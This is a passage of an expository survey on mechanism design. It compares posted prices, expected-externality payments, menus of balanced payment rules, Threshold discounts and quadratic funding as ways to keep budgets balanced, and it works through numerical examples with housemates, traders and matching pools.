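With one buyer and one seller, trade reduction cancels the only trade. The organiser can instead post a price in advance and let the two trade if both accept it. *Robust double auction mechanisms* (Yoon, 2021) confirms an earlier result that posted prices are the only deterministic mechanisms for two traders in which truthful reporting is a dominant strategy and budget balance and voluntary participation hold in every case.

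With one seller and two buyers, the lower bid can also serve as the price at which the higher bidder buys, if the seller accepts it. The losing buyer then sets a price that they neither pay nor receive. Yoon shows that if the rules forbid this kind of influence and all units trade at a common price, only posted prices remain, although they may differ between possible sets of traders. Kuzmics and Steg, in *On public good provision mechanisms with dominant strategies and balanced budget*, find a similar restriction for public projects. If people with the lowest possible value gain nothing from taking part, the group has to fix a threshold for each person in advance. It builds the project if everyone's value exceeds their threshold, and not if anyone's falls short.

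Posted prices can miss most of the gain. Suppose the probability that the buyer's value exceeds x is e⁻ˣ, and the probability that the seller's cost is at most x is eˣ⁻¹⁹ for x between 0 and 19. The gain from a trade is the distance between the cost and the value, so the expected gain from efficient trade is the probability that x lies between them, added up over all x. For x up to 19 this probability is always

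e⁻ˣ × eˣ⁻¹⁹ = e⁻¹⁹

These values of x contribute 19e⁻¹⁹, and those above 19 add e⁻¹⁹, for a total of 20e⁻¹⁹. At any posted price, the buyer and the seller each expect to gain at most about e⁻¹⁹. The best posted price therefore achieves only about a tenth of the possible gain, and replacing 19 with a larger number can make that share as small as we like.

*Efficient Two-Sided Markets with Limited Information* (2020), reviewing earlier work, notes that guaranteeing a constant share of the gain requires weakening truthfulness to truthfulness in expectation. But an organiser who relaxes the budget requirement instead can give such a guarantee with dominant strategies. *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* (Bei, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a mechanism, based on take-it-or-leave-it offers from a randomly chosen side, that is truthful in dominant strategies and avoids a deficit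 on average. The best proven guarantee for this approach is 1/e of the possible gain, or about 37 percent, according to *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026).

Posted prices look better when measured by total welfare, which includes the object's value to a seller who keeps it. The best posted price guarantees about 73.8 percent of the maximum total welfare. But if the seller values the object at 90 and the buyer at 100, not trading still achieves 90 percent of the maximum.

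Liu, Qin and colleagues prove that, if truthfulness in expectation is enough, the best mechanism for one buyer and one seller always achieves at least half of the possible gain. This holds for any independent distributions with a finite expected gain, and for some distributions the share is arbitrarily close to half. Earlier work had placed the worst case between 31.7 and 73.6 percent. The organiser must know the distributions, and voluntary participation holds only on average for each trader.

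Bei and colleagues extend the guarantee to markets with many buyers and sellers and restrictions on who may trade with whom, while keeping the budget exactly balanced for every set of reports. They also calculate that an outside subsidy of 1 percent of the possible gain raises the guarantee from 50 to at least 56.6 percent, and one of 10 percent raises it to about 73.5 percent. *Second-Best Trade Is Half Efficient in Multidimensional Markets* (2026) proves the same guarantee of one half for a general class of markets in which a trader may value different items differently.

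The guarantee is higher for less extreme distributions. Liu, Qin and Wang (2026), in *From Bilateral Trade to Matching Markets*, find a worst case of about 72.5 percent when the distribution of buyers' values has a monotone hazard rate, a common regularity condition. This result also assumes truthfulness in expectation.

### When the reports reveal a better outcome

Parkes and colleagues object that participants may refuse to accept a result that their own reports show to be inefficient. They prefer an exchange that carries out every trade the reports support, so that nobody can complain afterwards about a forfeited one. In the order book, the third buyer bid 12 and the third seller asked 10. If the organiser cancels their trade, they would both gain by trading outside the exchange at 11.

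If traders expect such deals, honest bidding is no longer a dominant strategy. Suppose the cancelled pair always trades afterwards at the midpoint of their reports. The second buyer, whose value is 17, would pay 12 after bidding honestly. By bidding 11.50, this buyer would drop to third place, have the trade cancelled, and then buy from the third seller for 10.75. The organiser must therefore be able to stop the cancelled pair from trading later.

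Giving up efficient outcomes is hard when people can continue to negotiate. Continued bargaining may even be better for them. *Sequential Bargaining Mechanisms* shows that, with one buyer and one seller, some procedures that continue as long as the two expect to gain do better on average than the best one-shot mechanism if delay hurts the seller more than the buyer.

An exchange that carries out every trade with a reported gain also loses some worthwhile trades, because its traders shade their reports. This hidden loss can be smaller than the visible one. In Yoon's comparison with two traders on each side, an auction that carries out every trade the bids allow, at the midpoint of the market-clearing prices, loses only about 6 percent of the gain in equilibrium, against 17.7 percent under McAfee's rule. The 6 percent figure depends on traders shading by the equilibrium amount, whereas the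 1/k limit on McAfee's loss requires only that they recognise honesty as their best strategy.

A group that ignores one member can avoid some of the embarrassment by drawing the lot before collecting reports and never asking that member for one. But if the lot excludes the housemate with value 9, that housemate can still offer the winner 7.50 for the car. The housemate with value 1 would then have a reason to bid more than 1 in the hope of reselling it, so the housemates would also have to rule out resale.

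## Keep balance and efficiency, and weaken the truthfulness guarantee

An organiser who needs exact balance, but does not want to cancel worthwhile trades or leave anyone out, can settle for a weaker form of truthfulness. When honesty is a dominant strategy, it is a person's best choice even if they know everyone else's report, but nobody in a sealed-bid auction knows all the other reports. People who favour this compromise therefore think the stronger guarantee is rarely needed and not worth the money or value lost to it. They require only truthfulness in expectation, which means that honesty is best on average. An efficient mechanism can then balance its budget for every set of reports.

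### Charging for the average effect on others

VCG charges each person for the loss they actually cause. The expected-externality mechanism instead charges each person for the loss that a report like theirs causes on average, and divides that charge equally among the others. Kenneth Arrow, and separately Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, developed this mechanism in the 1970s.

Suppose each of the three housemates thinks the others' values for the car are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. A housemate who bids z takes the car from the higher of the other two bidders if that bid, m, is below z. The chance that the higher bid is below m is m²/100, so the average loss to the others is

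∫₀ᶻ m × (2m/100) dm = z³/150

With honest bids of 9, 6 and 1, the payments are as follows.

| Housemate's bid | Charge | Half of the others' charges | Net payment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4.86 | 0.72 | 4.14 | 4.86 |
| 6 | 1.44 | 2.43 | −0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 3.15 | −3.14 | 3.14 |

The budget balances for any bids, because each housemate's charge is split equally between the other two. The housemates together gain the full 9, and each gains more than under the Bailey-Cavallo rebates.

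Honesty is best on average. If a housemate with value v bids z, the bid wins with probability z²/100, so the expected gain before adding a share of the others' charges is vz²/100 − z³/150. Its derivative, z(v − z)/50, is positive when z is below v and negative when z is above v. The housemate's share of the others' charges does not depend on z, so bidding v maximizes the total expected gain.

The same argument works for any group decision. In the general form that d'Aspremont and Crémer (2024), in *Bayesian implementation, efficiency, and independence classes*, use, gᵢ is the total value the others can expect from the chosen outcome, given i's report. Participant i receives

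gᵢ − (sum of the others' g) / (n − 1)

Participant i's expected utility is therefore i's own expected value plus gᵢ, minus an amount i cannot influence. The first two terms add up to the group's expected total value, and an honest report maximises this total because the mechanism then picks the best outcome in every case. Groves's proof has the same structure but uses the others' actual value instead of their expected value. The payments balance for the same reason as the housemates' charges.

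A housemate who learned the other bids would no longer want to bid honestly. If the first housemate knew that the others had bid 6 and 1, they could bid just above 6, still win the car, and cut their charge from 4.86 to about 1.44. If the second housemate knew about the bid of 9, they would bid 0 and save 1.44. The organiser therefore has to keep the bids secret until all are in.

### Beliefs and participation

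The charges are correct only if the organiser and the participants share the same beliefs about everyone's values. Suppose the organiser charges z³/150 for a bid of z, but one housemate thinks the others' values lie between 0 and 7. That housemate calculates that the bid causes an average loss of z³/73.5, so the charge covers only 49 percent of the harm. This has the same effect as multiplying the second price by 0.49, so the housemate's best bid is v/0.49, about twice the true value v. The bid stops rising at 7, which the housemate believes is certain to win. Someone with a value of 3 would bid about 6.1. The budget would still balance, but the car might go to someone who doesn't value it most.

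The mechanism also assumes that values are independent. Suppose the housemates' values tend to rise and fall together, so that someone with a value of 9 expects high bids from the others. The organiser can base the charge for each bid on the beliefs of someone whose true value equals that bid. But a housemate with a value of 9 who bids 6 then pays a charge based on the beliefs of someone with a value of 6, while still expecting the others to bid high, and may gain from the difference.

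Groups of three or more can still balance the budget when their members' values are correlated. If each person has a finite list of possible values, almost every pattern of correlation allows an efficient, exactly balanced mechanism that is truthful in expectation, according to *Balanced Bayesian Mechanisms* (d'Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet, 2004). With correlated values, a person's report also reveals what they expect the others to report, so the organiser can use a scoring rule to reward reports that predict the others' well. Large enough rewards outweigh any gain from lying. But the organiser has to know how each possible value changes a person's beliefs, and the participants may have to accept very large bets.

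People who already know their own values may also refuse to take part. Suppose the two neighbours have each put 0.5 into a fund for a lamp that costs 1, and each neighbour's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. They buy the lamp if their values add up to more than 1. If one neighbour reports v, the other's expected gain, after paying half the cost, is v(1 − v)/2. Each neighbour receives this amount for their own report and pays the corresponding amount for the other's.

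With values of 0.4 and 0.8, these amounts are 0.12 and 0.08, so the second neighbour pays the first 0.04. They buy the lamp and the budget balances, whereas no efficient mechanism with dominant strategies could balance the budget in every case. But the first neighbour pays a net 0.46 for a lamp they value at 0.4.

Averaged over the other neighbour's possible values, an honest neighbour with value v gains

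v²/2 − 1/12

This is negative for anyone whose value is below about 0.41. Before learning their own values, each neighbour would expect to gain 1/12, so both would sign a binding agreement then. Hellwig (2021), in *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences*, notes the same pattern for public projects in general, and adds that the budget would no longer balance if people could opt out after learning their values.

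The mechanism therefore suits agreements that people make early. As examples, d'Aspremont and colleagues list treaties to reduce pollution, joint research ventures and contracts between a firm and its suppliers. A government can also make participation compulsory for everyone in a locality.

The three housemates would take part voluntarily even after learning their values. An honest housemate with value v expects to gain v³/300 + 5/3, compared with v/3 from drawing lots for the car. The first amount is larger for every value from 0 to 10, by at least about 0.38. The housemates start with equal claims to the car, whereas a seller who owns an object outright gives up more by joining. This is why Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem still rules out voluntary efficient trade without a subsidy in that case.

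### From balance on average to balance in every case

The expected-externality mechanism is one case of a general method. When values are independent, an organiser can take any mechanism that is truthful in expectation and has no deficit on average, and adjust its payments so that they balance for every set of reports. The adjustment doesn't change the outcomes or give anyone a reason to lie or leave. Börgers and Norman studied this result in 2009, and Bei and colleagues give a short proof.

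The organiser first hands back the expected surplus in fixed amounts, which do not depend on the reports. Let mᵢ be what participant i then pays on average, given i's own report, and let μᵢ be the average of mᵢ over all of i's possible values. The μs add up to zero. The organiser now charges i

mᵢ − [sum over the others of (mⱼ − μⱼ)] / (n − 1)

Participant i's report doesn't affect the second term, which averages zero because the others' values are independent of i's. The average payment for each report therefore stays the same, and so do the incentives. In the sum of all payments, each difference mⱼ − μⱼ is added once and subtracted n − 1 times, divided by n − 1 each time, so the differences cancel and leave the sum of the μs, which is zero.

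The housemates' second-price auction collects 5 on average, so each housemate first gets a fixed 5/3 back. A housemate who bids z pays z³/150 on average before this rebate. Putting these numbers into the formula gives the same net payments as the expected-externality mechanism: 4.14, −0.99 and −3.14.

Rescaling fails because it changes the average payment for each report. Halving the second price halves the average charge from z³/150 to z³/300. Sharing the actual revenue equally makes a bidder's average rebate rise with their bid. For a bidder at 6 who expects honest rivals, bidding another dollar raises the rebate by about 16 cents. Under the conversion, a bidder's average rebate is the same for every bid.

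Many balanced payment rules have the same average payments. In a 2026 paper that Odahara discusses, Le finds that the expected-externality rule has the smallest total variance among them. The other participants have to absorb each person's charge, and equal shares minimize the sum of their squares.

The housemates could also let one person carry all the risk. d'Aspremont and colleagues show that this works if that person's own value does not affect their beliefs about the others. Suppose the first housemate carries the risk and bids 9. The second-price auction then collects about 6.57 on average, and the organiser pays half of that, about 3.29, to each of the other two. In this case the auction collected only 6, so the first housemate also pays the missing 0.57. When revenue is above the average, the first housemate keeps the excess.

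These adjustments average zero whatever the first housemate bids, so honesty is still that housemate's best strategy on average. What the other two receive depends only on the first housemate's bid, so honesty remains a dominant strategy for them. The organiser therefore has to weaken the guarantee only for the first housemate. That housemate gains only 2.43 from this arrangement, but a fixed payment from the other two could make up for it.

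d'Aspremont and colleagues also give the exact condition under which an organiser can balance every mechanism that is truthful in expectation. The organiser must be able to collect any total from the participants, even one that varies with their reports, without tempting anyone to lie. Setting this total equal to the original mechanism's deficit, or minus its surplus, then balances the budget. With only two participants, the condition holds only if their values are independent.

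Exact balance is harder to keep when participants can find out each other's values. *Efficiency with(out) intermediation in repeated bilateral trade* (Lamba, 2022) studies a buyer and a seller who meet in every period and whose values change over time. An intermediary can charge both traders a fee and then run VCG, covering losses in some periods with profits in others. As long as the intermediary never expects to lose by continuing, the traders could achieve the same trades with payments that balance in every period. If the traders may learn each other's current values, the intermediary can still support efficient trade, but exactly balanced payments cannot.

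### Several payment rules and a worst case

Odahara gets exact balance from a different kind of uncertainty. The organiser publishes several balanced payment rules before bidding and selects one afterwards. Participants do not know how likely each rule is, and they judge each bid they could make by the rule that would cost them the most.

| Housemate's bid | Second-price payment | Rule A | Rule B | Worst case |
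|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 6 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 0 | 0 | |

Rule A charges the first housemate the second-price payment and divides the revenue between the other two. Rule B charges the other two their second-price payments and gives the revenue to the first housemate. The organiser assigns these roles by name before anyone bids, so they don't depend on who wins. Each housemate's worst case always equals their ordinary second-price payment, so someone who looks only at the worst case has no reason to lie. The worst cases add up to 6 even though neither rule collects any money overall, because rule A is the worst case for the first housemate and rule B is the worst case for the others.

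Two rules are enough to balance any mechanism that never runs a deficit. But participants must not be able to influence which rule the organiser selects, learn anything about the selection before they report, or insure themselves against it. A clearing house could, for example, base the selection on an outside event that happens after participants bid.

The method would fail if everyone knew how often the organiser used each rule. With equal odds, the first housemate would pay 3 on average and the others would receive 1.50 each, which are not the second-price payments. No other odds would work, because an average of balanced payments is also balanced, while the second-price payments add up to 6. A lottery with known odds is therefore useful only when the payments already balance on average over its draws. For one buyer and one seller, *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade*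 (2026) gives a way to make such payments balance under every draw without changing the expected payments.

If participants know the odds only partially, exact balance is still possible, but the payments are larger. Odahara works this out for a menu of three rules, where participants know that the organiser uses each rule at least a certain share of the time. Each cell gives the payments of the housemates with values 9, 6 and 1, in that order.

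| | No minimum share | At least 1/6 each | At least 4/15 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 6, −3, −3 | 8, −4, −4 | 14, −7, −7 |
| Rule 2 | 3, 0, −3 | 2, 2, −4 | −1, 8, −7 |
| Rule 3 | 3, −3, 0 | 2, −4, 2 | −1, −7, 8 |

In the last column, the first housemate might pay 14 for an evening worth 9. A different menu could reduce this payment, but if participants know that every rule has some minimum share, no menu can protect all three from a loss under every rule. The two who do not get the car avoid a loss only if they never pay anything. Their payments must also average zero in their worst case, so each payment must be zero under every rule. Balance then requires the first housemate to pay nothing under every rule, which contradicts the required average of 6.

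The incentive to be honest is weak even for a housemate with no information about the odds. If the housemate with value 6 bids 8.90, the first housemate still wins. Rule B still charges the bidder nothing, so their worst case is unchanged, but rule A now pays them 4.45 instead of 3. If they think the two rules are equally likely, they would gain about 0.73 on average by overbidding. Odahara points this out, and also shows that an adjusted menu can work for people who give some weight to their best case, provided the weight on the worst case is above 1/n, but the organiser would have to know that weight to design the menu.

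Odahara therefore recommends the menu only where the organiser is not allowed to keep any money, and considers Bailey-Cavallo rebates more reliable elsewhere. The housemates face no such ban, so they would have little reason to rely on everyone being that pessimistic.

### Beliefs that the organiser cannot check

The main objection to truthfulness in expectation is that the organiser has to know what participants believe about each other. Hellwig calls this assumption "highly implausible". Suppose three or more people are deciding on a public project, and the organiser knows that their values are independent draws from the same distribution, but not which distribution. Hellwig proves that no mechanism that treats everyone alike can then be efficient, balance the budget exactly and make honesty each person's best strategy on average for every such distribution.

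One reply is that the organiser can learn the distribution. d'Aspremont and Crémer point to internet applications that repeat the same mechanism very often and so produce reliable data on participants' values. But the data have to come from honest reports. An organiser could start with second-price auctions, in which honest bidding does not depend on beliefs, but regular bidders might bid below their true values if they expected the organiser to use those bids to set later charges. Repetition also undermines a menu of payment rules, because participants would learn how often the organiser uses each one.

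Defenders can also answer that mistakes about beliefs do not unbalance the budget, because the expected-externality payments add up to zero whatever people report. A small mistake also leads to only a small lie. If the housemates' charge is 5 percent too low, the best bid against honest rivals is about 5 percent too high. That would send the car to the wrong person only when two values are close, so the loss would be small. A clearing house that must not hold any money may prefer this risk to a guaranteed surplus.

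Hellwig shows that for public projects, the total VCG surplus, not just each member's share, is likely to be close to zero when the group is large. A large group therefore gains little by giving up dominant strategies, unless its rules forbid even a small surplus. Small groups have more to gain, but they usually have less data for estimating their members' values.

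## Rescale the payments and accept some misreporting

The remaining compromise is to keep the budget balanced, choose the best outcome according to the reports, and set payments that make lying hard to profit from. Traders who could gain by lying will not always do so, because they have to notice the opportunity, guess what the others will report, and risk losing a good trade. Supporters therefore think such a mechanism can serve people better than a truthful one that wastes money or cancels trades.

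### The reply to the revelation principle

The revelation principle seems to rule this out, since a truthful mechanism can reproduce any other mechanism's equilibrium. Parkes and colleagues reply that the principle assumes people can compute their equilibrium strategies. Real traders have limited time and computing power, and know little about each other's values.

Under the midpoint rule, for example, a seller with a cost of 0.4 and a buyer with a value of 0.6 shade their reports too much in equilibrium to trade. A truthful copy of the mechanism would apply the same shading for them, so they wouldn't trade there either. But if each trader shades by only half the equilibrium amount in the original mechanism, the ask is about 0.46 and the bid about 0.54, so they trade at 0.50 and the original does better than the truthful copy.

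The argument therefore needs traders to fall short of equilibrium, since Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem still applies there.

### Five ways to divide the surplus

Parkes and colleagues set three limits on the discounts. Their total cannot exceed the surplus from trade, no discount can be negative, and no trader can receive more than their Vickrey discount. Within these limits, the organiser brings the discounts as close as possible to the Vickrey discounts. A trader's shortfall is the Vickrey discount minus the discount received. If the organiser measures distance by adding up the shortfalls, every way of handing out the whole surplus is equally good. Other measures determine which trader should get each additional dollar.

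| Rule | Distance it minimises | Resulting discounts |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Sum of squared shortfalls, or the largest shortfall | Vickrey discount minus a common amount C, or nothing if that is negative |
| Small | Sum of shortfalls, each divided by the Vickrey discount | Smallest Vickrey discounts first |
| Large | Sum of shortfalls, each multiplied by the Vickrey discount | Largest Vickrey discounts first |
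| Reverse | Product of the ratios of Vickrey discount to actual discount | The same for everyone, but never above the Vickrey discount |

When shortfalls are squared, a dollar reduces the distance most if it goes to the trader with the largest shortfall, so the organiser pays that trader until the shortfalls are level. Under Small, a dollar reduces the distance by 1/11 if it goes to a trader with a Vickrey discount of 11, but only by 1/36 if that discount is 36. Under Large, the reductions are 11 and 36. Reverse maximises the product of the actual discounts, which for a given total is largest when the discounts are equal.

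A fifth rule, Equal, ignores the Vickrey discounts and splits the surplus equally among those who trade.

In the four-trader exchange, each seller's Vickrey discount is 36, the winning buyer's is 11, and the surplus is 36. Under Threshold, C is 18, so each seller gets a discount of 18 and the buyer gets none.

| Rule | Seller of A receives | Seller of B receives | Winning buyer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
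| Threshold | 28 | 23 | 51 |
| Reverse | 22.50 | 17.50 | 40 |
| Large | 46 or 10 | 5 or 41 | 51 |
| Small | 35 or 10 | 5 or 30 | 40 |
| Equal | 22 | 17 | 39 |

The sellers tie under Large and Small, so their payments depend on how the organiser breaks the tie.

### How much a trader can gain by lying

A trader's regret is the most they could have gained by misreporting, given the others' reports. Under any rule that satisfies the three limits, a trader's regret equals their Vickrey discount minus the discount they received.

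The proof begins with an honest trader, who gains exactly the discount received. As with the Fractional rule, no report can raise that gain above the Vickrey discount. But a trader who knew the other reports could gain within a cent of that limit. The winning buyer, whose critical value is 40, could bid 40.01 for the pair and nothing for anything else. The trade would still go ahead, and the buyer would pay at most 40.01 because discounts are never negative. Sellers can do the same by raising their asks. The best possible gain is therefore the Vickrey discount, and the regret is that amount minus the discount received.

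If the organiser hands out the whole surplus, the traders' regrets add up to the total Vickrey discounts minus the surplus. This is the VCG deficit, which is $47 in the exchange. A rule that respects the limits can only affect how this $47 of regret is divided among the traders. The regrets are 18, 18 and 11 under Threshold, 23.50, 23.50 and 0 under Reverse, and 0, 36 and 11 under Large.

Threshold makes the largest regret as small as possible. Every trader who receives a discount has a regret of exactly C, and the others have Vickrey discounts of at most C, so nobody's regret exceeds C. To bring the largest regret below C, the organiser would have to give a larger discount to everyone who already receives one, but the current discounts use up the whole surplus.

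Equal breaks the third limit because it gives the winning buyer a discount of 12, which is more than the Vickrey discount of 11, so the formula for regret no longer holds. If this buyer bids just over 40, the surplus falls to 25 and the buyer pays only about 31.67. The buyer's gain rises from 12 to 19.33, which is above the Vickrey discount. The losing buyer, who values the pair at 40, could also gain by bidding just over 51, winning, and paying about 39. The pair would then go to the buyer who values it less.

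Parkes and colleagues expect people to lie more as their regret grows, and at an increasing rate. Moving a dollar of regret from a trader with a lot to a trader with little then reduces the total amount of lying, which favours Threshold. A different assumption can favour Large. If traders lie only when they could gain more than 15, both sellers are tempted to lie under Threshold, but only one is under Large.

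### Threshold when traders have competition

Threshold works better in the order book with buyers at 20, 17, 12 and 9 and sellers at 4, 7, 10 and 17. Under VCG, three buyers pay 10 each and three sellers receive 12 each, which leaves a deficit of 6. Spreading this deficit over the six traders gives a C of 1. In *Shapley Value Based Pricing for Auctions and Exchanges*, Lindsay (2017) states the rule that a winning buyer pays the VCG payment plus C, or the bid if that is lower. All three buyers therefore pay 11 each, and all three sellers receive 11 each.

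The buyer with value 20 gains 9 by bidding honestly. Any bid from 12 to 20 leads to the same price. The buyer can save almost the whole dollar of regret only by bidding just above 10, but a bid just below 10 would lose the trade and the gain of 9. A buyer who does not know the other reports therefore has little reason to try.

Parkes and colleagues prove that a buyer who receives a Threshold discount gains nothing from moderate shading, provided the buyer would make the same trade if any one of the other traders left. The four-trader exchange lacks this kind of competition. If the seller of A asks 20 instead of 10, the Vickrey discount for the seller of B also falls, C drops from 18 to 13, and the seller of A receives 33 instead of 28.

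For a broader comparison, Parkes and colleagues return to the buyer who thinks the critical value is equally likely to lie anywhere within d of their true value. Suppose the buyer takes C as given and shades by s. If the critical value lies y below the true value, with y above s, the buyer wins and gains s or y − C, whichever is larger. Adding this up over all y from s to d gives

sC + [(d − C)² − s²]/2

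as long as s + C is at most d. The derivative is C − s, so the best shading is C, or d/2 if that is smaller. The table applies their formulas to two budgets for the buyer's average discount, and shows the best shading as a share of d. Full Vickrey discounts would require a budget of 0.25d.

| Rule | Budget of 0.10d | Budget of 0.15d |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Fractional | 0.24 | 0.15 |
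| Reverse | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Equal | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Small | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Large | 0.50 | 0 |

The Large rule performs very differently at the two budgets. With the bigger budget, the buyer does best to bid truthfully. With the smaller one, the organiser can reward only Vickrey discounts so large that the buyer does better to give up on a discount and shade as if there were none. Threshold ranks second with the bigger budget and first with the smaller one. As before, the figures leave out the other traders' shading.

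### When approximate truthfulness is a meaningful promise

A mechanism is approximately truthful if nobody's regret exceeds a fixed amount, whatever people report. Lubin and Parkes (2012), in *Approximate Strategyproofness*, compare this amount with the effort and discomfort of manipulating. Traders may have to gather information about their rivals or work out the best lie, and some dislike lying. If these burdens outweigh the largest possible regret, honesty is the sensible choice. When regret is at most $1, a trader who would need an hour to find the right lie has little reason to look for it, but a firm whose software submits a million bids a day has more.

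Threshold minimises the largest regret for each set of reports, but on its own it does not guarantee a fixed limit on that regret. The largest regret is 1 in the order book and 18 in the four-trader exchange, and it would be 18,000 if everything in the exchange were worth a thousand times as much. To name a fixed limit, an organiser has to know something about the market, such as how much competition each trader faces.

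Lubin and Parkes survey several weaker promises. An organiser can promise that regret will stay below the limit in 95 percent of cases, or that it will fall towards zero as the number of participants grows. Regret is calculated as if people knew all the other reports, so it usually overstates the temptation to lie. The organiser can instead limit what people could expect to gain from a single lie, given only their beliefs about the others.

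Low regret does not guarantee small lies or small losses. Suppose the buyer with value 20 in the order book bids 10.01, and the seller with a cost of 10 asks 11. Each could gain at most 1 by lying alone. When both lie, only two trades remain, the buyer with value 20 does not trade, and the total gain falls from 28 to 18.

### Matching funds that must fit a pool

Charitable matching funds have the same budget problem. *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, 2018) proposed quadratic funding, in which a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If 100 people give $1 each, the project receives $10,000, of which a sponsor pays $9,900.

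The match is meant to overcome free riding. Suppose n people each give c dollars, so the project receives (n√c)². If one of them gives a little more, the sum of the square roots rises by 1/(2√c) per dollar, and its square rises by

2n√c × 1/(2√c) = n

Each person therefore keeps giving until n more dollars for the project are worth one dollar to them. The last dollar of funding is then worth 1/n of a dollar to each person and one dollar to the group, so the level of funding is efficient.

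If the pool is too small, the sponsor can pay only a fraction a of each match. An extra dollar from one contributor then brings the project that dollar plus a(n − 1) dollars in matching funds. People stop giving when a dollar of funding is worth 1/(1 + a(n − 1)) to each of them, so the last dollar is worth

n / (1 + a(n − 1))

to the group. With 100 contributors and a equal to 0.1, this is 100/10.9, or about 9.2 dollars. The group would gain a great deal from more funding, but no single contributor has a reason to provide it. Without any match, the last dollar would be worth 100. Buterin and colleagues use the approximation 1/a, which is accurate for large groups.

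Suppose that when a project has F dollars, another dollar is worth 100,000/F to the group, in equal shares. The efficient amount is $100,000. With a equal to 0.1, the project gets $10,900, and with no match it gets $1,000. Each person gives $10 in all three cases, so the differences in funding come entirely from the match. If the value of further funding fell more slowly as F grew, a smaller match would also make people give less.

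Uniform scaling also favours projects with few backers. When a is 0.1, funding for a project with ten equal contributors stops when another dollar would create $5.30 of value. With a hundred contributors, it stops at $9.20, so moving a dollar from the smaller group's project to the larger group's would increase total value. Pasquini (2020) finds in *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* that such differences grow as the pool shrinks relative to the required matches.

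Pasquini studied two rounds on Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software. Gitcoin multiplied every project's match by the same constant, a, so that the total equalled the pool. The full matches would have cost about 10 to 20 times the available money, so a was between 0.05 and 0.1. In the main categories, the required matches exceeded the pool within four days, although the rounds lasted 16 and 19 days. Gitcoin's *Quadratic Funding* (2026) still describes a shared pool that projects divide according to the quadratic formula.

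Small changes in the formula can matter. According to *Mechanisms to Fund Open Source*, real rounds divide the pool in proportion to the full quadratic amounts, without first subtracting the contributions. If the pool covers a tenth of those amounts, someone who is the only donor to their own project gets back $1.10 for each dollar they give. Under the version Pasquini describes, a project with one donor gets no match.

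Quadratic funding is not truthful even without scaling. Contributors do not report their values, and how much they should give depends on what the others give. In the example, a person should give $10 if the other 99 give $10 each, but about $19.60 if they give $5 each. The original result is that giving is efficient in equilibrium. Freitas and Maldonado point out in *Quadratic Funding with Incomplete Information* that this result assumes people know each other's values. Scaling the match removes this efficiency.

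A smaller match makes cheating less profitable. Someone who gives $1 to their own project from each of 20 accounts would get back $400 with full matching and $58 when a is 0.1, which is still nearly three times the $20 they put in. Project teams can also agree to back each other. Pasquini found that at least 20 percent of team members' contributions to other projects were reciprocated, which could reflect either collusion or goodwill.

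In *Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding*, Pasquini (2022) later proposed that the organiser distribute only the pool and keep the contributions for future rounds. Donors then pay for influence over how the organiser divides a fixed sum. Pasquini argues that the last dollar tends to become equally valuable across projects. But contributing is worthwhile only if a project's last dollar is worth more than the average by a certain margin, and not every project can be above average. The proposal therefore tends towards the best division but does not guarantee it.

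### Rebates for a project with too much money

When people contribute more than a project costs, the organiser has to decide how to return the surplus. In *Designing Rebate Rules in Public Goods Provision*, Rouault and Zoroğlu (2025) start from properties that a good rebate rule should have and ask which are compatible.

No rule has both of the following properties. The first is that people who contribute the same amount get the same rebate. The second is that if someone who contributes at least the average cost per person gives more, their rebate rises by at least the extra amount, unless the extra money pays for a larger version of the project. Suppose three towns contribute 4, 7 and 2 to a bridge that costs 12, and there is no larger version. If the first town raises its contribution from 4 to 7, its rebate must rise by at least 3. The second town has also contributed 7, so it must get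 at least 3 too. The two rebates would then total at least 6, which is more than the surplus of 4.

Rouault and Zoroğlu also consider a rule under which anyone who would get a rebate within a smaller group still gets one after others join. This rule is incompatible with always returning some of the surplus, because the newcomers' money may pay for a larger version of the project and leave no surplus.

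They then weaken these requirements and arrive at a single rule, the Proportional Rebate with Threshold, which differs from the Threshold rule for exchanges. Only people who contribute more than the average cost get a rebate, and they share the surplus in proportion to their excess. If three towns contribute 7, 7 and 2 and the average cost is 4, the rebates are 2, 2 and 0. If the first town gives 8 instead of 7, its rebate rises by 0.86. The rebate would rise by 0.60 if rebates were proportional to contributions, and by 0.50 under a rule based on the Shapley value, which pays each person their average effect on the surplus over all possible orders of joining.

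These figures show how much of an extra dollar comes back, but not how much people will give, because Rouault and Zoroğlu treat contributions as fixed. Under the rule, a town that values the bridge highly but gives only 2 still pays less than the others, so it has a reason to free-ride.

### Behaviour that nobody knows in advance

An organiser who rescales payments cannot tell beforehand how much value misreporting will destroy. Threshold has no limit on the loss like the 1/k limit under McAfee's rule, and two overcharging sellers can still destroy the whole surplus of the four-trader exchange. Parkes and colleagues hold the other reports fixed in their theorems and leave a full equilibrium analysis to later work.

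Low regret may not last, because traders who meet repeatedly learn about each other's bids and can try out lies. Some researchers look for mechanisms in which finding a profitable lie is computationally hard, but Lubin and Parkes warn that hardness results usually concern the worst case, and typical cases may be easy.

The organiser also loses some practical benefits of truthfulness. Lubin and Parkes note that participants in a truthful mechanism can follow simple advice, and that researchers can use the reports as data about what participants want. They cite school officials who chose a truthful way of assigning places partly because students would not need to game the system. Under a rescaled rule, the best-informed participants gain most from lying, and an organiser who wants to improve the rule has to work from reports that the rule has already distorted.

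Lubin and Parkes think that truthfulness in expectation gives up most of these benefits too. They also observe that few mechanisms in use are fully truthful. Search engines sell advertising and the US Treasury sells debt through auctions in which bidders can gain by misreporting. Such auctions can evidently operate for years, but we cannot infer from this how much value is lost to misreporting.

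## How much participants misreport when truthfulness is only approximate

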